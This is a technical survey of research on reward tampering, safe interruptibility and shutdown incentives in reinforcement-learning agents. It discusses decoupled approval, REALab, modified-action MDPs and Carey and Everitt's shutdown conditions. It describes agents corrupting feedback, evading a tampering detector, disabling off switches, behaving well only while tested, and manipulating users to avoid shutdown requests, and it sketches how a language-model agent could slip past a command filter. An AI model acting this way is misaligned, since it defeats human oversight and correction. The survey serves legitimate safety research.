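An agent that judges plans by its present reward function has no reason to seek correction. An alternative is to make the agent's reward depend on what the user actually wants, written Θ*, which the agent can neither see nor change. The user's feedback is then only evidence about Θ*. Every path from feedback to reward passes through the agent's later actions, as in D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, so feedback can raise the reward only by helping the agent act better. In the grid, this agent goes straight to the user and then collects the diamond.

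The designers have to tell the agent how to interpret feedback, because it never observes Θ* and can't check its interpretation. If they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. It also still has an incentive to get more information, possibly by interrogating the user.

Another approach is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an envelope in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if we instead tell it to maximise what somebody would have written had we never switched it on. This approach needs no rule for interpreting feedback, but the agent has to predict how people would have behaved in a situation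 that never happened. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent may also ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

Armstrong and colleagues give exact conditions for safe learning. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen, and let μ be the environment it is in. A process for learning a reward function R is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

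P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible environments. In other words, the environment determines the right reward function, and the agent's history only provides evidence about the environment. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, which means that no policy changes the reward function the agent expects to end up with on average. If some policy does, the process is riggable.

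Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under either reward function:

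| Choice | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother under both functions. But a child who asks the father ends up with the doctor function and scores 1, while a child who asks the mother ends up with the banker function and scores 9. A child who maximises the final score therefore asks the mother, giving up a guaranteed point to control which function they "learn".

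Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice that is certain to leave it worse off under every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, some way of reassigning the reward functions leads the agent to make such a sacrifice.

An unriggable learning process can still give an agent an incentive to behave badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns reward if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

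They also trained agents on a grid version of the career example. The money is one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Until the agent asks somebody, it gives each reward function equal weight. A counterfactual agent instead uses the answer the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her, which the researchers treat as correct.

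| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and goes for the money, because asking would leave it with the harder task. In the third, which is unriggable but influenceable, it asks the father because he is nearer, even though his answer may be wrong. Only the last row is uninfluenceable, and the two agents do equally well there.

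These examples are tiny, and the parents in them give fixed answers. Armstrong and colleagues concede that with real overseers, a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle much more in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its reward in an uninfluenceable way but ignores future changes to the learning process when it plans. The agent then has no incentive to stop people from replacing a process that causes trouble.

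### Rewarding beliefs about the state

A secure reward function doesn't help if its input is false. In another version of the grid, the agent can see only four squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. To maximise its measured reward, it covers all four squares with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

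Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Observations then affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs and have no direct arrow into it, which removes the path A₁ → C₂ → O₂ → R₂. An agent that predicts what it will see has reason to track where the real diamonds are, since it can later remove the pictures. If it has just taped a picture of a diamond over its lens, seeing a diamond shouldn't make it believe that the goal area contains one.

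The reward function now has to take those beliefs as input, which creates a new version of the preservation problem. Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the model changes but the reward function doesn't, the agent may start to pursue the opposite of its original goal. An agent that foresees this has an incentive to preserve its predictive model, along the path A₁ → M₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃, where M is the model and B the belief. As with reward functions, an agent that ignores future changes to the model doesn't have this incentive.

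Belief-based rewards also work only if the agent can observe enough to tell whether it has done the task, and the designers can interpret its beliefs correctly. The second condition is hard to meet if the beliefs are the internal activity of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle use the agent's whole history instead, and give reward only for one known sequence of good actions. But anyone who knew that sequence could program the agent to follow it.

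The strength of the agent's incentive to tamper with a sensor depends partly on whether the agent also uses it. Covering a camera that it shares with the reward function deprives the agent of information it may need, but if the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see where it is going.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a change to ordinary training that needs neither a model of the world nor a theory of what the overseer wants. The overseer gives an approval reward, which rates how desirable an action is overall, including its expected consequences, so the agent can maximise each rating separately, with γ = 0.

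Approval alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose the overseer gives a useful action 1 and a tampering action 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives next. If the agent receives a rating for the action it has just taken, the useful action gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Decoupled approval separates the action the overseer rates from the action the agent takes:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy.
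2. It independently draws a second action, the query, from the same policy.
3. It takes the first action, which may corrupt the feedback.
4. The overseer rates the query, and the agent receives this rating along with any corruption.
5. Training uses the rating to make the query more or less likely in future.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes the tampering action. A query about the useful action then gets an average rating of 1 + 10p, and a query about tampering gets 0 + 10p. The useful action's average rating is higher by 1 for any value of p. Tampering still raises the ratings, but equally for both queries, so training does not favour it.

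The proof follows the same reasoning. Write k for the query, δ for the overseer's true rating and c for the corruption. The average update to the policy is proportional to

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)]

where ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes the query more likely. The corruption term splits into two factors because the agent draws its action and its query independently. The last factor is zero, since the probabilities of all queries add up to 1 and making one more likely makes others less likely. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

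The causal path from the action through the corruption to the rating still exists, but training no longer credits the action for that rating and instead credits the query, which has no effect on the corruption.

### Experiments in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which agents can physically tamper with their feedback. The world stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks. Pushing one block corrupts the next reading, and pushing the other corrupts all later readings. In one task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode. The best policy is to collect the small apples first and then open the door.

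Uesato and colleagues trained several kinds of agent on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. Policy gradient and Q-learning are two standard families of learning algorithms.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
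| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% serves as a baseline for accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this baseline. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval without decoupling, because those agents tampered only when their route to the apples took them past a block. Decoupling would matter more in a task where opportunities to tamper are common.

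The tampering detector was a neural network that penalised the agent and ended the episode when it recognised tampering. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A detector that works well before training may therefore stop working once an agent can earn reward by evading it.

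Each result averages only two training runs, though the approval agents varied little between runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tested a nearly ideal overseer. A person would have to judge actions the agent never took, and might often judge them badly. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate.

The Q-learning version had a subtler problem, because the agent's action and query both depend on its current policy, which changes during training. The agent draws the two independently at any given moment, but when the policy favours tampering, it both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so high ratings tend to arrive with queries about tampering. This is a fork, action ← policy → query, which d-separation detects. Giving more weight to queries that the agent rarely makes corrects the problem. Without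 this correction, the Q-learning agent tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%. Since the two versions received the same kind of feedback and learned different behaviour, Uesato and colleagues conclude that the feedback an agent receives isn't enough to predict what it will learn to maximise. A diagram of the objective can therefore miss an incentive that comes from the learning algorithm.

The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. Flattery that puts an overseer in a good mood might come close to meeting it, but flattery that teaches the overseer to like flattering reports would not. In the earlier numerical example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering. Ratings for those queries then average 10p, compared with 1 for the useful action, so training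 favours tampering if the agent tampers more than a tenth of the time and the useful action if it tampers less. Decoupling would therefore give some protection if an agent rarely flatters its overseer at first, but it could reinforce flattery if the agent already does it often.

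## How learning algorithms respond when a supervisor overrides actions

Uesato and colleagues' two versions of Q-learning received the same kind of feedback but learned different behaviour. The learning algorithm also matters when a supervisor replaces some of an agent's actions with others during training. Some algorithms produce agents that avoid the supervisor, while others produce agents that act as if the supervisor will never intervene.

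### Interruptions as a temporary change of policy

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives no reward. The owners still care most about the boxes outside, but the robot now has more reason to stay in and sort. If the robot could disable its shutdown button, it might learn to do so.

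Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. Let π be the agent's own policy and π_INT the one the operator imposes, such as "stop moving". In state s, the agent follows the mixture

θI(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a | s)

where I(s) is 1 if the operator has called for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the call takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if the policy π it learns under these conditions approaches the one that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again.

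An agent can fail this test without touching any button. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, one action gives a reward of 0.9 per step in a state where the operator never interrupts. Another gives 1 per step but leads to a state where the operator may force the agent to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, the second action is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is more than the first action's 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75. An agent that maximises its actual reward therefore chooses the first action and avoids the state where the operator could interrupt it.

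Some writers argue that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong offer a counterexample. They take an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, though no real computer could run it, and prove that a modified version is safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense, in which its average shortfall shrinks to zero.

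Their analysis assumes a correct reward function, so that only interruptions distort what the agent learns. Operators also sometimes want an agent to take interruptions into account. If an operator stops a robot at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should leave its work in good order beforehand, but it won't do so if it doesn't expect the interruption.

### The chosen policy and the executed policy

Langlois and Everitt, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the idea to any change in an agent's actions. A modified-action Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with one more ingredient, a function

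P_A(a | π, s)

that gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The chosen policy is π, and the executed policy is whatever P_A makes of it. Langlois and Everitt call them the virtual and the empirical policy. Without a supervisor, the two are the same.

Suppose a robot's policy in some state is to turn left with probability 0.5, turn right with probability 0.3 and go forward with probability 0.2. A supervisor forbids going forward in that state and scales up the other two probabilities so that they sum to 1. Under the executed policy, the robot turns left with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and right with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

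P_A takes the whole policy as its input, not only the action the agent just picked. It can therefore describe a supervisor who first runs the policy in a simulator, or who examines a neural network's internal activity before letting it proceed. It can also describe unintended changes, such as a worn motor or errors from compressing a policy to fit on a small chip. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, treats this model as the closest formal match to a person briefly taking over the controls.

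### Two ways to avoid an override

To see when an agent gains by responding to a supervisor, Langlois and Everitt add the supervisor's rule for changing actions, P_A, as a node in the causal influence diagram. An arrow runs from P_A to each action because the supervisor can change any of them. Another runs from P_A to the decision node, the policy Π, because training under different rules can produce different policies even if the agent never sees the rule. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the diagram to make clear that the agent can't see the result of an override before it acts.

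A response incentive on P_A requires two paths from P_A to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it, since the first alone would carry only the agent's own reaction. The point where the two paths meet shows how the agent can gain:

- P_A → Π → A₁ → R₁ and P_A → A₁ → R₁ meet at the action, before the policy has affected any state. The agent gains by changing what it submits to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and others in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter checking its actions.
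- P_A → Π → A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and P_A → A₂ → R₂ meet only after the policy has affected the state S₂. The agent gains by moving to a state where overrides cost it less, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch. This is an adversarial state incentive.

Guidance for developers tends to focus on the second kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends override mechanisms that run outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges, so that the agent can't tamper with them. This prevents the agent from avoiding overrides by disabling the switch, but it could still avoid them by reaching states in which the supervisor sees no reason to step in. It also doesn't change the policy incentive.

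### What each objective takes into account

Reward maximisation means choosing the policy with the highest expected return after accounting for overrides. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a whole policy and keeping those that earn the most reward. They make no assumptions about how the environment works, so they favour any behaviour that raises the total reward, and the objective has both incentives.

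Most reinforcement learning algorithms do make assumptions, because this lets them learn faster. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Its target is the Bellman optimality equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. P_A appears nowhere in this equation. Its solution is therefore the same as for the problem without a supervisor, even though the agent learns from experience in which a supervisor kept stepping in. In the diagram, the objective deletes the arrows from P_A to the actions. The path around the policy disappears, and both incentives go with it.

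Sarsa, another standard algorithm, estimates the value of the agent's own policy instead of the best one. With a supervisor there are two policies to choose from. Virtual Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the chosen policy, whereas empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the environment received. After an executed action A in state S leads to reward R and next state S′, all three algorithms make the same kind of update:

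Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γX − Q(S, A)]

Here α is the learning rate and X is the estimated value of the next state. The algorithms differ only in X.

| Algorithm | X | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The largest Q(S′, a) | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Q(S′, A′), with A′ drawn from the chosen policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Q(S′, A′), with A′ the executed action | Yes | No |
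| Evolution strategy | None, since it compares whole policies | Yes | Yes |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing from the next state is worth 10, stopping is worth 0, and the supervisor stops the agent half the time. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the next state at 10, as does virtual Sarsa once its policy reliably picks the better action. Empirical Sarsa values it at 5 on average. If a detour that reduces the agent's reward by 3 would take it out of the supervisor's sight, the detour is worth 7, so only empirical Sarsa takes it.

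Empirical Sarsa lacks the policy incentive because the action A in its updates is always the executed action. When the supervisor replaces "forward" with "stop", the algorithm updates its value estimate for "stop" and leaves its estimate for "forward" unchanged. Its estimates account for overrides at later steps, but it chooses each action as if that action will not be overridden.

Orseau and Armstrong proved in 2016 that Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa they call Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible, but ordinary Sarsa is not. Virtual Sarsa generalises Safe Sarsa to overrides of any kind.

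### When learning settles down

The equations describe where learning would end if it ended. Langlois and Everitt prove that it does, for agents that keep a table with one estimate per state and action, provided that rewards are bounded and three conditions hold:

- The rule for picking the next action in the update settles down. For both versions of Sarsa, this means that the agent gradually stops exploring and picks the action with the highest estimate.
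- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. Setting α to one divided by the number of visits achieves this, as long as the agent visits every combination infinitely often.
- The equations have a solution.

A visit counts only if the environment receives the action. If a supervisor blocks a dangerous action every time, the agent never learns the action's value and the guarantee no longer holds. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start θ below 1 and raise it slowly, for instance as 1 − c/log t after t steps. This requirement is awkward for safety because the proof that an agent will ignore its supervisor assumes that the supervisor sometimes lets the dangerous action through.

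The third condition always holds for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa but can fail for empirical Sarsa. In one example, an agent with γ = 0.9 has three actions. The first gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, the second gives −2 and ends it, and the third gives 1 and returns the agent to the start. A supervisor replaces the third action with the second only if the policy picks the third with certainty.

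If the agent always picks the first action, trying the third once would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it should switch. If it always picks the third, the supervisor will replace its next choice, so the third action is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and it should switch back. Mixing the two doesn't help, because the third action is still worth more than 2 under any mixture. No policy is best by its own estimates, so the algorithm can't converge.

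### A supervisor who tests the policy in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a problem with a flawed reward function. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. The reward for completing the task is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw gives 1 more in either place. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

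Training lasted 10 million steps, and each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 runs. The last column of the table gives the average undiscounted return, calculated from the rewards.

| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
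| Honest conduct, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

Q-learning values the choice of reality at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 because its estimates do not account for the supervisor. The agent therefore keeps choosing reality even though the supervisor aborts almost every attempt. It started out honest because the code happened to break ties between untried actions in favour of completing the task. As it learned, its reward fell from nearly 2 to nearly −3.

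Empirical Sarsa learns to expect the abort and chooses the simulation, where nobody checks its behavior. It still does worse than an honest agent because none of its estimates link its behavior in simulation to the supervisor's decision in reality. The evolution strategy learns this link, but it needs orders of magnitude more experience. It behaves well in the test, then exploits the flaw when the supervisor allows it to proceed.

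Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that earn the least are "arguably" the most desirable here, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious. A supervisor who sees the agent exploit the flaw in every simulation knows to fix something. The evolution strategy's agent passes every test, so its supervisor learns nothing until the harm is done. The "arguably" is warranted because the Q-learning agent, though easy to catch, is no better behaved. If the supervisor were away for a day, the agent would exploit the flaw in the real world and collect the 2.8 it had estimated.

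### The off switch and the whisky

Two small grid problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) show that ignoring overrides can also be a fault. In the off-switch problem, an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its route passes through a cell where, half the time, an operator stops it and holds it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button off the direct route. An agent that skips the button averages less than (50 − 100)/2 = −25, so pressing it earns more reward, even though the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

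In the whisky problem, the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching the gold and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking makes 90% of its later actions random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want it to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained their four algorithms on slightly altered versions of the off-switch and whisky problems. Their whisky grid is smaller, so they made the random steps lead mostly away from the gold to ensure that drinking still hurt the agent's performance. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The training curves average 15 runs per algorithm. The paper gives the length of training as 100 million steps in one place and 10 million in another. Some virtual Sarsa runs oscillated on the off-switch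 problem, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate of 0.1. A fixed rate also violates the second convergence condition, because the sum of its squares is infinite.

No algorithm handles both problems correctly by itself, because each either takes overrides into account in both or ignores them in both. Q-learning evaluates the whisky as if the agent will still walk straight to the gold after drinking, so it counts the whisky as a gain of 5 points with no downside. The algorithm cannot distinguish between an override that protects people and damage the agent has done to itself.

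The designer of a learning algorithm can tell when an action was overridden and can make the training records reflect it. In an experiment by Leike and colleagues, an interruption replaces the agent's "left" with "up", which leaves the agent where it is. If the algorithm records "up", it learns that going up there has no effect, which is harmless. If it records "left" instead, it learns that going left often fails, and the button that disables interruptions becomes attractive. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to record the executed action before their off-policy agent ignored the interruptions.

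For the whisky, the designer should do the opposite and record the action the agent chose. Stumbling then counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the flask. This works only if the override depends only on the current state and the agent's choice there, so it can't handle a supervisor who decides after watching what the policy does in other states.

### Why the on-policy distinction fails

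Leike and colleagues explained these patterns by the standard distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy that generates its experience. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy while following another. They expected off-policy algorithms to ignore interruptions and on-policy ones to respond, and the results matched. Rainbow, an off-policy method based on Q-learning, was indifferent to the off switch and drank the whisky. A2C, an on-policy method, pressed the button. When they gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it avoided the whisky.

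Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict how it responds to overrides. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it evaluates the agent's current policy, yet it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Even if overrides make virtual Sarsa off-policy, because the executed policy is no longer the one it evaluates, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy and learn different things from the same supervisor. An algorithm's response depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run, and in particular on which next action goes into the update.

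In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) call a learning rule neutral if, given the state, the executed actions and the current estimates, its update doesn't depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning meets this condition, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't because its update includes a next action that the operator may have imposed.

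They mainly study what happens when several agents learn together. Adam and Bob ride in two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, and Adam's controls still work, but the way Bob's car has learned to drive keeps Adam from using them.

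Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve this, because Bob's car treats Adam's braking as part of its environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that neutral rules are enough if every agent explores enough, sees all the agents' actions and learns the value of the combination. An agent that learns only about its own actions also needs a signal that an interruption has occurred, so that it can leave out the affected observations.

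### Leaving out or replacing interrupted experience

Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving out interrupted experience is likely to introduce another bias when there is a single agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a risky action gives 10 half the time and -10 the other half. Without interruptions, the risky action averages 0. But if the supervisor always steps in when the risky action starts to go wrong, an agent that learns only from uninterrupted episodes sees it give 10 every time and prefers it to the safe action.

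In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) proposed replacing the experience an agent loses during an override with simulated experience. When someone presses the override button, software disconnects the learning agent from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a virtual copy of its surroundings. The agent continues to collect simulated reward while a person steers the real robot to safety. Before the learning agent regains control, a frozen copy of it drives the robot to a state with the highest reward the agent has seen, so the learning agent doesn't experience any reward lost while the robot returns to work.

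In the test grid, an agent that was never interrupted earned a reward of 9,967 over 1,000 steps. An agent whose interruptions began only after training earned 5,655 and did not try to prevent them. An agent still learning would have a lot to gain by disabling the button. The simulation is meant to hide that gain, but it must closely match the real task to do so. If the simulated task is harder than the real one, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to press it.

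### Policy gradients and language models

Developers widely use policy-gradient methods to train language models, and these methods fit none of the earlier categories neatly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the policy in the direction

G ∇log π(a | s)

where G is the total reward that followed action a. Actions that came before high reward become more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

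Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a small problem in which the agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a mechanism tends to execute whichever action the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to choose the best action every time and received −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy chose the worst action most often and received 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and received −0.54, so it neither ignored the mechanism nor took advantage of it. Langlois and Everitt say that REINFORCE differs from all the other algorithms, but leave an exact explanation to future work. A2C, another policy-gradient method, is probably the better guide to ordinary interruptions. It pressed the button in Leike and colleagues' off-switch problem.

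None of these experiments trained a language model, so any conclusion about one is an inference. Suppose a language model works as an agent on a computer, and a filter sometimes replaces its commands. If training gives credit to the command the model wrote, and the filter reacts only to that command and the current state, then the filter is mathematically part of the environment. The policy gradient then points towards higher actual reward, overrides included, and both incentives are present. The model could gain by wording a command so that the filter passes it, or by changing a setting beforehand so that the filter never runs.

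Leaving the filter's replacement commands out of the update wouldn't remove the second incentive. The model's earlier commands would still be credited with the rewards that followed, which an override can reduce. Q-learning avoids this by using an estimate of the best possible future in place of the actual one, but a small change to the algorithm can remove this protection. Leike and colleagues report that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if its updates add up the actual rewards of three steps instead of one. Training on the total reward of a whole episode is the extreme case, because it adds up the actual rewards of every step.

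If a supervisor tests the model in a separate episode, the gradient does not credit the model's behavior there for the freedom it earns later. In the simulation experiment, a policy-gradient agent would probably behave like empirical Sarsa, exploiting the flaw in both places and choosing the simulation. If the test and the real task shared one total reward, good behavior in the test would get credit for what followed, and training could produce the evolution strategy's policy of behaving well only while watched.

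If nobody overrides the model during training, P_A has no effect on what it learns. Training then gives it no direct reason to avoid or tolerate a supervisor. Its reaction to the first override after deployment depends on how it generalises from other experience, which the convergence theorems don't cover.

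## Shutdown and obedience to human instructions

An agent can obey every command to stop and still gain reward by making those commands rarer. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that learns to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot could refuse to stop, for instance by opening a new window when the user tries to leave. It could also avoid disobeying her by steering the conversation so that she never asks it to stop.

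A small game, adapted from one of their counterexamples, separates the two problems:

1. The user wants the chatbot to continue (L = 1) or to stop (L = 0), each with probability 1/2. The chatbot can't see L.
2. The chatbot manipulates her (D₁ = 1) or doesn't (D₁ = 0).
3. She lets it continue (H = 1) or asks it to stop (H = 0). Without manipulation, she asks exactly when she wants it to stop. With manipulation, half of the users who want it to stop fail to ask.
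4. The chatbot sees H and decides whether to continue (D₂ = 1) or stop (D₂ = 0).
5. S = 0 if the chatbot has shut down and 1 if it hasn't. The user's utility U is 0 after a shutdown, 1 if the chatbot continues as she wished and −3 if it continues against her wishes.

Carey's thesis prints this utility as S(3L − 4), which doesn't give the average stated there. S(4L − 3) gives that average, as well as the values 1 and −3 above.

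Suppose the chatbot earns 1 for continuing and 0.1 for manipulating, perhaps because a flattered user types more. It never stops, and the user's average utility is (1 − 3)/2 = −1. The designers then change the reward so that, once a user has asked it to stop, the chatbot earns 0 for stopping and −1 for continuing. It now obeys every request. Without manipulation, half the users let it continue, and its average reward is 0.5. With manipulation, three quarters do, and its average reward is 0.75 × 1.1 = 0.825, so it manipulates. As a result, a quarter of all users stay in a session they wanted to end, and average utility is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, compared with 0.5 if the chatbot had not manipulated anyone.

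The new reward gives the chatbot a response incentive on the request, as the designers intended. But the chatbot also has an instrumental control incentive on it. If the chatbot manipulated the user without changing her request, it would earn only 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem, also called a shutdown game in Carey's thesis, as a structural causal influence model in which one agent makes two decisions, D₁ and D₂, along a path D₁ ⇢ H ⇢ D₂ ⇢ S ⇢ U. The dashed arrows allow other variables in between. U is the human's utility, and the agent may be maximising something else. S is separate from D₂ because a decision to stop can fail, for instance if the agent used its first decision to build a helper program that nobody can switch off. S is 0 only when the agent and all such helpers have stopped. H is a structure node, so the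 human can follow any fixed rule, however irrational.

They then state three conditions. Here, o is what the human observes before deciding, and U_{S=0} is the utility she would get if the agent shut down.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If somebody made the request, the agent would certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o], then H = 0. The human asks for shutdown whenever she can expect to be worse off without it.
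- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down leaves her no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant.

The definition of obedience uses an intervention because an agent that prevented every request would otherwise count as obedient, since it would never disobey one in practice. A weaker version requires obedience only to requests that actually occur. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses an even weaker standard, which an agent can meet while resisting shutdown for a time or influencing the decision, as long as it shuts down later.

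Vigilance formally represents a human who is informed and free to choose, but it covers only part of that idea. Suppose a harmless session is worth 1 to the user, a harmful one is worth −3, and she can't tell them apart. If a tenth are harmful, letting a session run is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so she can let them all run and still count as vigilant. If half are harmful, the average is −1, so she has to end them all to be vigilant. Better information would let her end only the harmful ones. She would also count as vigilant if the agent frightened her into stopping it too often, because only failing to request a needed shutdown counts against vigilance.

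Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if switching it off would black out a city, a vigilant human might have no reason to request shutdown.

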